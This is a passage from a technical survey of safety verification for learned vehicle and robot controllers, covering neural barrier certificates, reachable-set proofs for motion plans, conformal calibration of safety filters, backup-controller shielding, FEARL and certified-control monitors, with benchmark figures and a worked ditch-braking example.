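| Benchmark | Dimensions | Units per hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | dReal's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 (drone and obstacle) | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
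| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | not applicable |
| Cart-Pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

The method verified all six barriers on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. On Barrier 2 it was about 380 times as fast as dReal. But only the last two benchmarks include a control input, so in the other four the verifier doesn't have to prove that a suitable action exists.

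In the Cart-Pole result, the barrier keeps a cart with a hinged pole within 2 m of the centre of its track. The verifier examined pole angles of up to 30° and cart speeds of up to 3 m/s. The conditions as printed don't rule out the pole swinging past 30°, so the guarantee applies only while the pole stays within that limit.

### Why cost grows with dimension

The number of regions grows with dimension, as do the grids for computing backward reachable tubes, because each added dimension multiplies the number of cells. Barrier 4 and Cart-Pole use networks of the same size, but the system with one more dimension had 119 times as many regions and took 85 times as long. The systems differ in other ways, so this is only a rough guide. If two more dimensions each multiplied the time by 85, a six-dimensional vehicle model would take about six months on the same computer.

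Exact methods have the same problem because the boundary of a higher-dimensional region crosses more pieces. In SEEV's experiments without the training penalty, networks with eight units per layer had 26 to 40 boundary pieces for a three-dimensional aircraft model and 2,868 to 6,371 for the six-dimensional spacecraft. Ren and colleagues' method took about 5,000 times as long on a six-dimensional system with 20 units as on a two-dimensional one with 32.

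A ground vehicle's position, heading, speed and roll already make up five dimensions. A terrain-based barrier like Gupta and Xiao's also takes a map of ground heights as input, and each cell of the map adds another dimension. None of these experiments comes close to verifying such a barrier over all possible terrain.

### Proofs about whole motion plans

An alternative is to prove that one particular plan is safe instead of covering every state. This matters for *generative planners*, which propose a whole path at once, because they often have millions of parameters, while the tools that compute guaranteed bounds can handle only a few hundred units. A diffusion planner starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a path emerges, and a flow-matching planner follows a learned flow from a random sample to a path. A vision-language model can write a list of waypoints from a photograph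 and an instruction.

Nath and colleagues avoid verifying the planner. They train a small network (two hidden layers of eight units in most experiments) to steer the vehicle along whatever path it receives, so a new path requires no retraining. They then treat one path from the planner as fixed and compute a *reachable set* for every time step. Here, each set is a box guaranteed to contain every state the vehicle could be in, given a range of starting states and disturbances. The plan is safe if no box touches an obstacle and the last box lies within the goal.

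Suppose the vehicle starts braking at 10 m/s, between 29.5 and 30.5 m from the edge of the ditch, at a rate that can vary between 2 and 4 m/s². After one second it is between 20.5 and 22.5 m from the edge, and it stops between 4.5 and 18 m away. None of these ranges includes the edge, so braking is safe for every starting distance and braking rate considered.

The boxes are deliberately too large, so a box touching an obstacle does not prove that a collision can happen. Nath and colleagues' drone example is convincing because seven actual collisions also occurred in simulation. The tracking controller has to be small because larger networks make the boxes looser. With a planner network of 756 units in the loop, the boxes grew without limit although the actual paths stayed close together.

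The method prepares a library of plans in advance and keeps only those it can certify. As the vehicle drives, the planner requests a new path, and the vehicle follows the most similar path in the library. A larger library is likely to contain a closer match. If 5% of the planner's proposals are close enough to the requested path, and all of these can be certified, drawing 60 proposals at random gives a 95% chance that the library contains a close enough path. This calculation assumes no disturbances.

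In simulation, a drone following a diffusion planner's plans without feedback stayed safe in 78.5% of 126 cases. Adding only the tracking controller raised this to 94.4%. On a simulated ground vehicle, plans from a vision-language model were safe in only 16% of 50 trials, even with the tracking controller. For the same ranges of starting states, the certified plans are safe in every case the system model allows.

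Nath and colleagues also tested a real wheeled robot that steers by turning its two drive wheels at different speeds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planned two routes from an image and a written request. One avoided all the objects on the way to the goal, and the other passed over a food item but avoided the rest. The robot stayed inside the computed boxes. This is evidence that the model matched the robot on those routes, but two indoor demonstrations can't show how well the disturbance bound would hold on mud or loose stones.

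Certifying a plan for a drone with a 12-dimensional state took 36 minutes, about as long as Vertovec and colleagues needed on a slower computer for the four-dimensional Cart-Pole. The plan proof can handle more dimensions because it examines only states near one path over five seconds. The guarantee doesn't cover a vehicle that starts elsewhere or that a collision pushes outside the boxes. The computation is also too slow to run while driving, although checking a set of stored boxes against new obstacles took 0.12 seconds. If every stored plan is blocked, the vehicle needs another safe option.

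### What every proof assumes

All of these proofs start from a model of the dynamics. In some of their experiments, Nath and colleagues replaced the equations of motion with a neural network trained to imitate them. The resulting proof is just as rigorous, but it is about the network. The guarantee applies to the real vehicle only if the network's error lies within the allowed disturbance.

Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues wanted a neural network to drive the US Army's autonomous Polaris MRZR, an off-road vehicle, through a series of waypoints. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, they used the proof checker KeYmaera X to prove that every state in a defined safe region has a safe action, and that such actions keep the vehicle safe until it reaches the next waypoint. Their first safe region was too cautious to be practical, so they relaxed it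 and revised the proof.

The proof treats the vehicle as a point on flat ground that can change its steering instantly. The resulting safety check worked well with a simple simulated vehicle that also steers instantly. A real steering wheel takes time to turn, and checking the proof by computer can't detect that mismatch because it only rules out errors in the reasoning. Kopylov and colleagues state that they still need a formal model that more closely matches the real MRZR.

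Proofs that allow for disturbances also need a limit on their size. Ice on the route to the ditch would cause disturbances that exceed a limit set for gravel and wet grass. Nath and colleagues assume that the limit is known in advance, but note that engineers can estimate it from data.

The first barrier condition also depends on having the right failure set. If engineers learned that set from demonstrations, it may omit hazards such as a ditch that no driver approached. A verifier can prove that the vehicle will stay out of the learned set, but it cannot detect such an omission.

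### When the vehicle misjudges its own state

The proofs for the ditch also assume that the controller knows p and v exactly. If the distance estimate can be wrong by at most 1 m and the speed estimate by at most 0.5 m/s, the controller can allow for the error by assuming that the ditch is 1 m closer and the vehicle 0.5 m/s faster than estimated. At an estimated 10 m/s on gravel, full braking must then begin at an estimated distance of 14.8 m instead of 12.5 m. *Measurement-robust* barrier functions build an allowance like this into the second condition. It is hard to find a reliable bound on the error of a neural network that uses camera images, especially in fog.

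*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) builds on *perception contracts*. A contract specifies a set of estimates that the perception system may produce for each true state. The real system's estimate must always fall in that set, and the controller must keep the vehicle safe whichever of those estimates it receives. Researchers have used such contracts to verify lane keeping and drone landing.

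A contract starts from the true state, which a moving vehicle doesn't know, so Miao and colleagues work backwards from the estimate to the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these were the true state. If the camera-based estimate of the distance to the car ahead is 20 m, and the set contains distances from 15 to 22 m, the controller plans for 15 m. They prove that this keeps the vehicle safe if the set always contains the true state and if an action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

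The second assumption suits a single hazard ahead better than hazards on both sides. In one example, Miao and colleagues measure risk by distance from the lane centre. A car at the left edge and a car at the right edge then have equal risk, but steering right moves the first back towards the centre and sends the second out of its lane.

Tests of the method simulated cruise control with lane keeping in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With two standard vision networks, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in 45 runs, which were all the runs in fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 runs safe and increased the time to finish by an average of 2.8%.

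Miao and colleagues traced the other 12 failures to moments when the set did not contain the true state. They had learned the sets from about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, and on test data the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At that rate, a system that updates ten times a second would have a set that misses the true state almost once a second on average. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same one of the three steering controllers, so the effect of a miss probably depends on how the controller reacts. The theorem requires the set to contain the true state every time, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that no method of learning the set from data can ensure that.

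## Statistical guarantees for learned constraints

When engineers can't prove that a learned component is correct in every state, they can use *conformal calibration* to bound how often it is wrong. This method sets a threshold from held-out data. The bound doesn't rule out errors, and it holds provided that new cases resemble the held-out ones. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size.

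### Setting the threshold

Suppose a safety filter gives every proposed action a danger score and blocks those that score at or above a threshold. For the utility vehicle, the score could be its stopping distance on gravel divided by its estimated distance to the ditch. With perfect estimates, every unsafe action on gravel would score at least 1. Errors in real estimates give some unsafe actions lower scores, so the threshold must be below 1 to block them.

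Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, set the threshold as follows:

1. Collect n unsafe actions that played no part in training the filter, and compute their scores.
2. Choose δ, the largest acceptable probability that the filter accepts an unsafe action, and set k to the whole part of δ(n + 1).
3. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold.

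With n = 99 and δ = 0.05, δ(n + 1) is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-smallest score.

The proof is a counting argument. If a new unsafe action comes from the same source as the other 99, and no two scores are equal, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The filter accepts the action only if it scores below the fifth-smallest of the original 99, which puts it among the lowest five of the 100. The probability of this is 5/100, or k/(n + 1) in general, which is never more than δ. The guarantee holds for any score, but a bad score lowers the threshold and makes the filter refuse more safe actions.

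For δ = 0.01, the engineer needs at least 99 unsafe examples. With 98, δ(n + 1) is 0.99, so k is zero and there is no score to use. Even the lowest score would leave a 1 in 99 chance of a miss, which is slightly too high. In general, n must be at least 1/δ − 1, so a bound of one in a million takes 999,999 unsafe examples, while a 5% bound takes only 19. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used this method to calibrate a driver warning system because recordings of dangerous situations are scarce.

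### What the bound means

The 5% is the chance that the filter accepts an action, given that the action is unsafe. The chance that an accepted action is unsafe also depends on how often the planner proposes unsafe actions.

The bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the actual error rate varies between calibration sets. With 99 examples and δ = 0.05, about one set in ten produces a filter that misses more than 8% of unsafe actions. With 999 examples, one in ten misses more than about 5.9%. An engineer who wants a guarantee for one particular filter can choose a stricter threshold. Using the second-smallest of the 99 scores instead of the fifth-smallest gives 96% confidence that the filter misses at most 5% of unsafe actions,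 but it also makes the filter refuse more safe ones.

The counting argument relies on *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but successive moments of a single drive usually aren't, because each depends on the one before. Mootz and colleagues therefore took one unsafe action from each of 598 recorded episodes.

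New cases can be related to each other even if each is exchangeable with the calibration set. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely need more than one warning about an imminent collision. It matters more to a fleet operator, whose vehicles might all miss the same kind of hazard on the same day. Luo and colleagues found that failures were not highly correlated in two datasets of real driving.

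### From one decision to a whole journey

The bound applies to each decision, and a long drive contains many. Suppose the utility vehicle's planner proposes an unsafe action once in every 1,000 decisions, and the filter accepts 5% of those. If the vehicle makes one decision per second, it carries out an average of 0.18 unsafe actions per hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

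1 − (1 − 0.00005)³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 16%

in an hour and about 83% in ten hours.

Errors may not be independent, though. If they come in bursts of 60, the average is still 0.18 per hour, but only about 0.3% of hours contain a burst, so assuming independence overstates the chance of at least one error in a given hour. Assuming independence can also understate risk. Suppose the filter checks the vehicle's approach to a ditch ten times and has a 5% chance of missing the danger each time. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing it all ten times would be about one in ten trillion. But if tall grass hides the ditch, the filter may make the same mistake at every check, and the true chance may be close to 5%.

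Errors can also concentrate on one type of hazard. In a simulated maze, one of Mootz and colleagues' camera-based filters, calibrated to δ = 0.02, accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions but 15.3% of those made unsafe by a randomly placed block. The overall bound held, but the filter would accept far more than 2% of unsafe actions on a vehicle that often meets such blocks.

### Checking a learned reachable tube by sampling

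Sampling can also test whether a region of states is safe. When the state has too many variables for a grid, a neural network can approximate the safety value function and, from it, the backward reachable tube. The states outside this learned tube form a claimed safe region, but some may be unsafe.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, bound the unsafe share. They draw N random states from the claimed region, simulate the learned safety controller from each one and count the k runs that fail. They then find an ε for which

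Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i states from N. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if a share ε of the region is unsafe. If that chance is at most β, the engineer can be at least 1 − β confident that the unsafe share is no more than ε. For example, if 1,000 simulations produce no failures, the engineer can be 99% confident that at most 0.46% of the region is unsafe.

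This bound comes from *scenario optimisation*, which solves a problem using a random sample of its constraints and then bounds the probability that the solution violates a new constraint. Here, each sampled state is a constraint, and the method may discard the k that fail. Lin and Bansal prove that conformal calibration can be written as a scenario optimisation problem, and the two methods give the same bound.

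The method was tested on three simulated cars that had to avoid each other, a problem with nine dimensions. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 samples failed, which gave 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the region claimed as safe was actually safe. Tolerating some failures lowered the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% but made the claimed region 45% larger.

This bound covers the whole simulated period from each starting state, not just a single decision. But it limits the unsafe share of the claimed safe region, not the unsafe share of the states a vehicle actually visits. For example, if the region includes states up to 100 m from the ditch and up to 10 m/s, and the learned boundary on gravel is 10 cm too close to the ditch at every speed, only about 0.1% of the claimed safe region is unsafe. Yet a vehicle that brakes only when it reaches the boundary will enter that unsafe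 strip every time. The simulations also depend on the dynamics model, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

### Adjusting the threshold while driving

*Adaptive conformal inference* drops the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced it for predictions whose outcomes become known soon afterwards. It replaces the fixed δ with a working value that changes after each prediction:

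δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the last prediction was wrong and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, an error lowers the working value by 0.0045, which makes the next prediction more cautious. A correct prediction raises it by 0.0005, so nine correct predictions offset one error.

If the working value falls below zero, the method becomes so cautious that it cannot err, which prevents errors from piling up indefinitely. Gibbs and Candès use this to prove that, after T predictions, the average error rate differs from δ by at most

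(max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

whatever the data. If δ₁, the starting value, is also 0.1, the limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.18 points after 100,000. The bound applies only to the average, so the errors can all come at the worst moments. The method also relaxes after a run of correct predictions, until errors reappear.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, applied this method to a safety filter for simulated cars that navigate from images. A learned network predicts the safety value of each proposed action. The baseline filter switches to a learned backup controller when this value falls below a fixed threshold. Their filter, ACoFi, adds a margin to the threshold. After each step, it uses the next image to revise the last prediction and records any overestimate of safety. It then sets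 the margin to a high percentile of past overestimates, using adaptive conformal inference to choose the percentile.

The tests of ACoFi used a Dubins car with two obstacles (16 runs per condition, 20% target error rate) and CarGoal, a harder task with fixed and movable obstacles (25 runs per filter). Some of the Dubins tests included random changes to speed or steering that were absent from training. The table gives averages per run. Each run lasted about 600 steps for the Dubins car and 1,000 for CarGoal.

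| Simulation | Unsafe steps, no filter | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Backup steps, fixed threshold | Backup steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Dubins car, random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Dubins car, random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Dubins car, both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |
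| CarGoal, 10% target | 287.2 | 140.1 | 19.9 | 435.0 | 463.4 |

In the Dubins tests, ACoFi used the backup controller more often than the fixed filter did, so a higher fixed threshold might have worked as well. CarGoal provides better evidence for ACoFi because, with a 40% target, it used the backup slightly less than the fixed filter did (415.8 steps), reached slightly more goals (1.32 per run instead of 1.16), and had only 44.0 unsafe steps. Both filters still greatly reduced the number of goals reached, which was 5.92 per run without a filter.

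The table counts steps that the learned network rated as unsafe, not collisions with obstacles. The guarantee also covers only the network's ratings, and Huriot and colleagues call it "soft". It averages over all steps, including those under the backup controller. Huriot and colleagues state that the same error rate applies to the steps under the ordinary controller alone, but this doesn't follow. In the CarGoal runs with a 10% target, the ordinary controller drove for 537 of 1,000 steps. An average of 100 errors per 1,000 steps would meet the target even if all 100 occurred in those 537 steps, which would give the ordinary controller an error rate of 19%.

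### When the terrain or the controller changes

The main objection to conformal calibration is that exchangeability fails when a vehicle most needs protection. Suppose the ditch filter is calibrated on gravel, with a resulting threshold of 0.95. At 10 m/s, the filter lets the vehicle continue until it is about 13.2 m from the ditch. On wet grass, the vehicle needs 25 m to stop, so the filter accepts every unsafe proposal to continue when the vehicle is between 25 m and 13.2 m from the ditch. The 5% bound does not cover these cases because the calibration set contained none like them.

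Changing the controller can have the same effect, even on familiar terrain. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left the extension to a planner's actions to future work. Unlike random sampling, a planner searches for high-reward actions. If 100 of AlphaTruck's 600 candidate paths were unsafe and a filter missed 5% of them, five would pass on average. If unsafe paths tend to be faster, the planner will often pick one of those five.

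Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct an extreme example in which the model has the effect of the control backwards. A command that the model predicts will move the system towards the hazard actually moves it away. The original controller always gives this command and is always safe. The engineer measures the model's error under this controller and builds a new controller with a safety margin of that size. To keep the margin, the new controller reverses the command and enters the hazard on every run.

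Weighted conformal calibration gives more influence to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. If 80% of the unsafe examples come from gravel and 20% from grass, but the vehicle will meet equal numbers of each, the engineer counts each gravel case as 0.625 and each grass case as 2.5. The engineer must know the new proportions accurately, and the relation between what the filter observes and what happens next must stay the same. Weighting also can't help with ice if the calibration set has no examples from ice.

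When only the controller changes, the weights are easier to calculate, because the engineer knows how likely each controller is to choose each action. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a safe controller to limit how much more often a new controller may choose any action than the safe one does. They assume the environment doesn't change. They tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and biomolecular design, not on vehicles.

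*Robust* versions assume a limit on how much conditions can change and widen the safety margin to match. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies this idea to changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms. The guarantee fails if conditions change more than assumed, but Lindemann and colleagues note that assuming a large change can make the margin infinite, in which case a filter would block everything.

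Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate the limit for a changed controller from how sharply the dynamics and the controller's commands can vary between nearby states. This limit grows exponentially with the length of the run, so it can be very conservative on long drives. They recalibrate after each update and add the extra margin. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the model's error should have stayed within the calibrated margin in 90% of runs. It stayed within the margin in 66.8% of runs with a single calibration, 87.2% with recalibration alone and 99.8% with their method. All three controllers avoided every obstacle, including the two that fell short of 90%.

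The adaptive version needs no assumption about how the terrain changes, but it can respond to errors only after observing them. With Huriot and colleagues' settings for the Dubins car, five errors in a row reduce the working error rate from 20% to zero, at which point the backup controller takes over. At one decision per second and 10 m/s, the utility vehicle would travel 50 m over those five errors, twice the distance it needs to stop on wet grass.

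## Safety filters that correct the controller while it runs

The networks that drive robotaxis are far too large for a solver to verify. A *safety filter* avoids the need to verify them. It checks each action the controller proposes before the action reaches the actuators, and corrects or replaces any that would break a constraint. The engineer then has to verify only the filter, its model of the vehicle and the estimates it receives, and can retrain the controller without redoing the proof.

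### Correcting the action as little as possible

One kind of filter looks for the allowed action closest to the one the controller proposed. If u_nom is the proposed action, the filter solves this problem at every step:

minimise  ‖u − u_nom‖²  over all allowed actions u

subject to  dB/dt ≥ −αB.

The second line is the barrier condition, and α is called the gain. If u_nom already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

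In the ditch example, u is the braking rate and B is the distance to the ditch minus the stopping distance. At 10 m/s and 20 m from the ditch on gravel, B = 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 m and dB/dt = −10 + 2.5u. With a gain of 1 per second, the condition is −10 + 2.5u ≥ −7.5, so u must be at least 1 m/s². If the controller outputs u = 0, which would hold the vehicle's speed, the filter raises u to 1 m/s². It leaves an output of 3 m/s² unchanged.

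The gain determines how early the filter acts. At 0.5 per second, the filter first requires braking 32.5 m from the ditch, and at 20 m it requires 2.5 m/s². At 2 per second, it requires no braking until 17.5 m. Both settings keep the vehicle out of the ditch if the model is right, but the higher gain leaves less room for error.

The function B must account for the vehicle's braking limits. If B is only the distance p to the ditch and the gain is 1 per second, the condition becomes v ≤ p. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s satisfies this until it is 10 m from the ditch, but it needs 12.5 m to stop. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) points out that a non-negative value of B does not by itself ensure that at least one action within the vehicle's limits satisfies the condition.

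### Switching to a backup controller

Other filters replace the controller entirely when its proposal fails a check. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, carefully developed controller takes over from a complex one. The paper compares it to the Boeing 777, which runs a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

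This design depends on *recoverable states*. A state is recoverable if the backup controller, starting there, avoids the failure set and reaches a region where it can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For the ditch, the backup can be full braking, and the final region is standing still short of the edge. At 10 m/s on gravel, the vehicle can recover from any distance above 12.5 m. A backup that brakes at only 2 m/s² needs 25 m, so a poor backup makes the filter intervene earlier.

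The filter also needs to simulate the backup long enough for the vehicle to stop. Stopping from 10 m/s takes 2.5 seconds at full braking. If the filter simulates only 2 seconds, the simulation ends while the vehicle is still moving, so the filter must treat 10 m/s as unrecoverable however far away the ditch is.

*Model predictive shielding* applies the check before every action. It simulates the controller for one update interval and then the backup, and accepts the action only if the whole simulated path is safe. With updates every 0.1 seconds, a vehicle holding 10 m/s covers 1 m before it can brake, so the filter lets it continue until it is 13.5 m from the ditch.

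The safety proof works by induction. Each accepted action leads to a state from which the filter has already checked the backup. If the next proposed action fails its check, the filter runs that backup. The backup therefore must be safe from every state in which the filter might call it, but not from other states. Braking on wet grass doesn't meet this requirement. The filter switches to full braking at about 13.5 m, and the vehicle still enters the ditch at about 7 m/s. Cruise's software also ran a backup from a state where it was unsafe when it pulled over with a pedestrian under the car.

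The final region must also be safe to stay in. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) requires the backup controller to keep the system inside it. A vehicle parked on a wet slope may fail this requirement by sliding. If other road users are moving, the filter must compare the backup's path with where they will be at each future moment.

### When a backup check is too cautious

A filter that checks only the backup can reject a controller that is driving safely. Suppose the utility vehicle's route crosses a railway line 20 m ahead, and the engineer counts standing on the rails as a failure, so the front of the vehicle must not come to rest between 20 and 32 m ahead. Model predictive shielding accepts each step until the next one would leave the vehicle unable to stop before the rails. It then brakes, so the vehicle never crosses, even if no train is coming.

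A method called gatekeeper searches for a later moment to switch to braking. If the vehicle drives on for 2 seconds and then brakes, it stops 32.5 m ahead, beyond the rails, so gatekeeper can allow the crossing. If gatekeeper searches only 1 second ahead, it finds no such moment and also stops the vehicle short of the rails.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) prove in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that gatekeeper accepts every action that model predictive shielding accepts, provided gatekeeper's search includes the same switching time. They also compare both in two simulations with Backup CBF, which makes minimal corrections but uses the backup's recoverable states as its safe region. In the first, a robot had to travel down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through, and the backup was to hide in a side pocket. In the second, a car had a clear lane ahead,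 and the backup was to change lanes.

| Share of steps with the main controller's action unchanged | Backup CBF | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Motorway | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |

Only gatekeeper got the robot to the end of the hallway. With the other two filters, the robot kept retreating to the pocket. On the motorway, those two filters triggered unnecessary lane changes.

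These figures are averages over five trials with simple hand-written main controllers. In the hallway, gatekeeper checked up to 10 seconds of normal driving followed by 12 seconds of backup, so it had to predict the obstacle's motion up to 22 seconds ahead. Such a long prediction is easy for an obstacle moving at a steady 3 m/s but unrealistic for a crowd. The filter must also predict what the main controller will do, which is difficult if the controller is a network that reacts to camera images.

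### FEARL: verifying the part that chooses the action

Some robot controllers use a *foundation model*, a large network pretrained on broad data, to interpret images and spoken or written instructions. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL, a framework that splits such a controller so that a small network makes the final decision.

The large part, the Controller, compresses the image and instruction into between 12 and 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small part, the Safety module, has two layers of 32 units and chooses the action from these numbers and readings from simple sensors, such as 11 lidar distances. The verifier checks the Safety module for every combination of numbers the Controller could output, so a safety result applies even when the foundation model misreads the scene.

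Engineers write the constraints in terms of the sensor readings. For example, if the three central lidar rays all read 0.2 m or less, the indoor robot must not drive forward. The verifier then looks for input regions in which the module always satisfies these constraints.

FEARL builds on *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which first divides the inputs into regions that appear safe or unsafe. The method reclassifies an apparently safe region as unsafe if a solver finds even one counterexample in it. It then merges unsafe regions to reduce their number, which can add some safe inputs to them. While the robot runs, the shield (another name for a safety filter) checks proposed actions only in these regions and replaces any that break a rule.

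FEARL's own certificate is statistical. In simulation, Corsi and colleagues set the verifier to ensure, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the certified volume contains violations. They tested FEARL in a two-dimensional arena, in indoor navigation with a wheeled robot and in outdoor navigation with a four-legged one. They ran the indoor task with both a custom Controller and SmolVLA, an existing model that turns images and instructions into robot actions.

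| Simulated task | Certified share of inputs | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 0.74% |

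The shield eliminated violations in every test, but it lowered the success rate more in some tests than in others. A replacement action can be safe without helping the robot finish its task. With SmolVLA, overriding about one step in 90 cut the success rate by 12 percentage points.

Corsi and colleagues prove a limit on how much the shield can reduce performance, but it is too loose to be useful here. The limit is at least the number of steps times the uncertified share of inputs times the highest possible return. For the SmolVLA task, with up to 500 steps and 8.8% of inputs uncertified, it allows a loss of 44 times that return.

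The team also ran a version of the indoor task on a real robot, 18 times with the shield, and also without it. The collision rate was zero with the shield and 27.8% without it, and the success rate was 61.1% either way. This is good evidence that the shield reduces collisions, although zero collisions in 18 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15% (at 95% confidence).

FEARL can enforce only constraints that can be checked from low-dimensional sensor readings. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a rule against placing a glass cup near the edge of a table, where enforcing the rule requires recognizing the cup. For the utility vehicle, a few lidar distances could reveal a wall but not whether the grass is wet. Filters that read camera images can enforce more of these constraints, but they are harder to verify.

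The rules can also miss hazards that the sensors detect. The rule against driving forward applies only if all three central rays are short, so a table leg that blocks one ray doesn't trigger it. The fixed threshold of 0.2 m suits a robot that moves about 6 cm per step, but a vehicle at 10 m/s needs a rule that includes its speed.

### Can an independent monitor see well enough?

Jackson and colleagues argue that a classic independent monitor is unlikely to be enough for an autonomous car. Their argument has five steps:

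1. Simplex protects against errors in the controller but relies on the main system's perception.
2. In an autonomous car, perception is more complex and error-prone than control.
3. Engineers can't verify this perception, because the networks are too large and nobody can specify precisely what they should output.
4. The monitor therefore needs simpler perception of its own. It should be *verifiable* (small enough to prove correct), *tolerant* (it intervenes only when necessary) and *sensitive* (it prevents collisions across a wide range of typical conditions).
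5. A monitor that is both tolerant and sensitive needs sophisticated perception, which makes it unverifiable.

The last step is the most open to dispute, because Jackson and colleagues support it with examples rather than a proof. In snow, a monitor that reacts to every nearby lidar point brakes for snowflakes, but one that ignores scattered points may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle is harder to verify.

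Their alternative, *certified control*, requires the main system to prove that its action is safe. The main system sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action and selected sensor readings, which the sensor has digitally signed so that the main system can't alter them. This certificate applies to a single action, unlike a barrier function, which covers a whole region of states. The monitor only has to check the evidence, which is much easier than finding it.

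To show that driving straight ahead is safe, the main system gives the monitor a certificate made up of lidar points. The monitor checks that the points all lie beyond the stopping distance, span the lane and leave no large gaps. The main system can omit points that hit snowflakes because enough points remain between them. If it wrongly omits the points that hit a fallen branch, it leaves a large gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.

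Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller. They proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification. The experiment did not include the digital signatures.

The proof covers only obstacles taller and wider than the permitted gaps. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it would approve driving into a ditch, since a ditch doesn't block the view ahead. The main system must also supply evidence for its actions that the monitor can check, which a single network that turns pixels into steering commands may not be able to do.

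The design that Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) propose in *Perception Simplex* amounts to a reply to the fifth step, although they do not present it as one. They argue that avoiding a collision requires knowing that an obstacle exists and where it is, but not what it is. That task is simple enough for a conventional lidar algorithm whose detection limits engineers can analyse. If the main network misses an obstacle that this algorithm finds, the safety layer intervenes.

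Those limits determine a safe speed. Suppose the algorithm detects any obstacle taller than 2% of its distance. It will detect a 0.5 m post from 25 m away. Ignoring reaction time, the utility vehicle can stop within that distance from up to 14.1 m/s on gravel or 10 m/s on wet grass. The algorithm detects a 10 cm kerb only within 5 m, so to stop for one, the vehicle must drive no faster than 6.3 m/s on gravel or 4.5 m/s on wet grass.

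This is a plausible answer on a paved road, where a vehicle should stop for almost anything standing in the lane. In a meadow, a monitor that doesn't classify obstacles will stop for tall grass, so the conflict between tolerance and sensitivity returns. The guarantee also assumes that data always arrive on time and without loss.

### When stopping is the hazard

Most backup controllers end by stopping the vehicle, which can still cause harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025, reprinted by CleanTechnica) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for confirmation added to the congestion.

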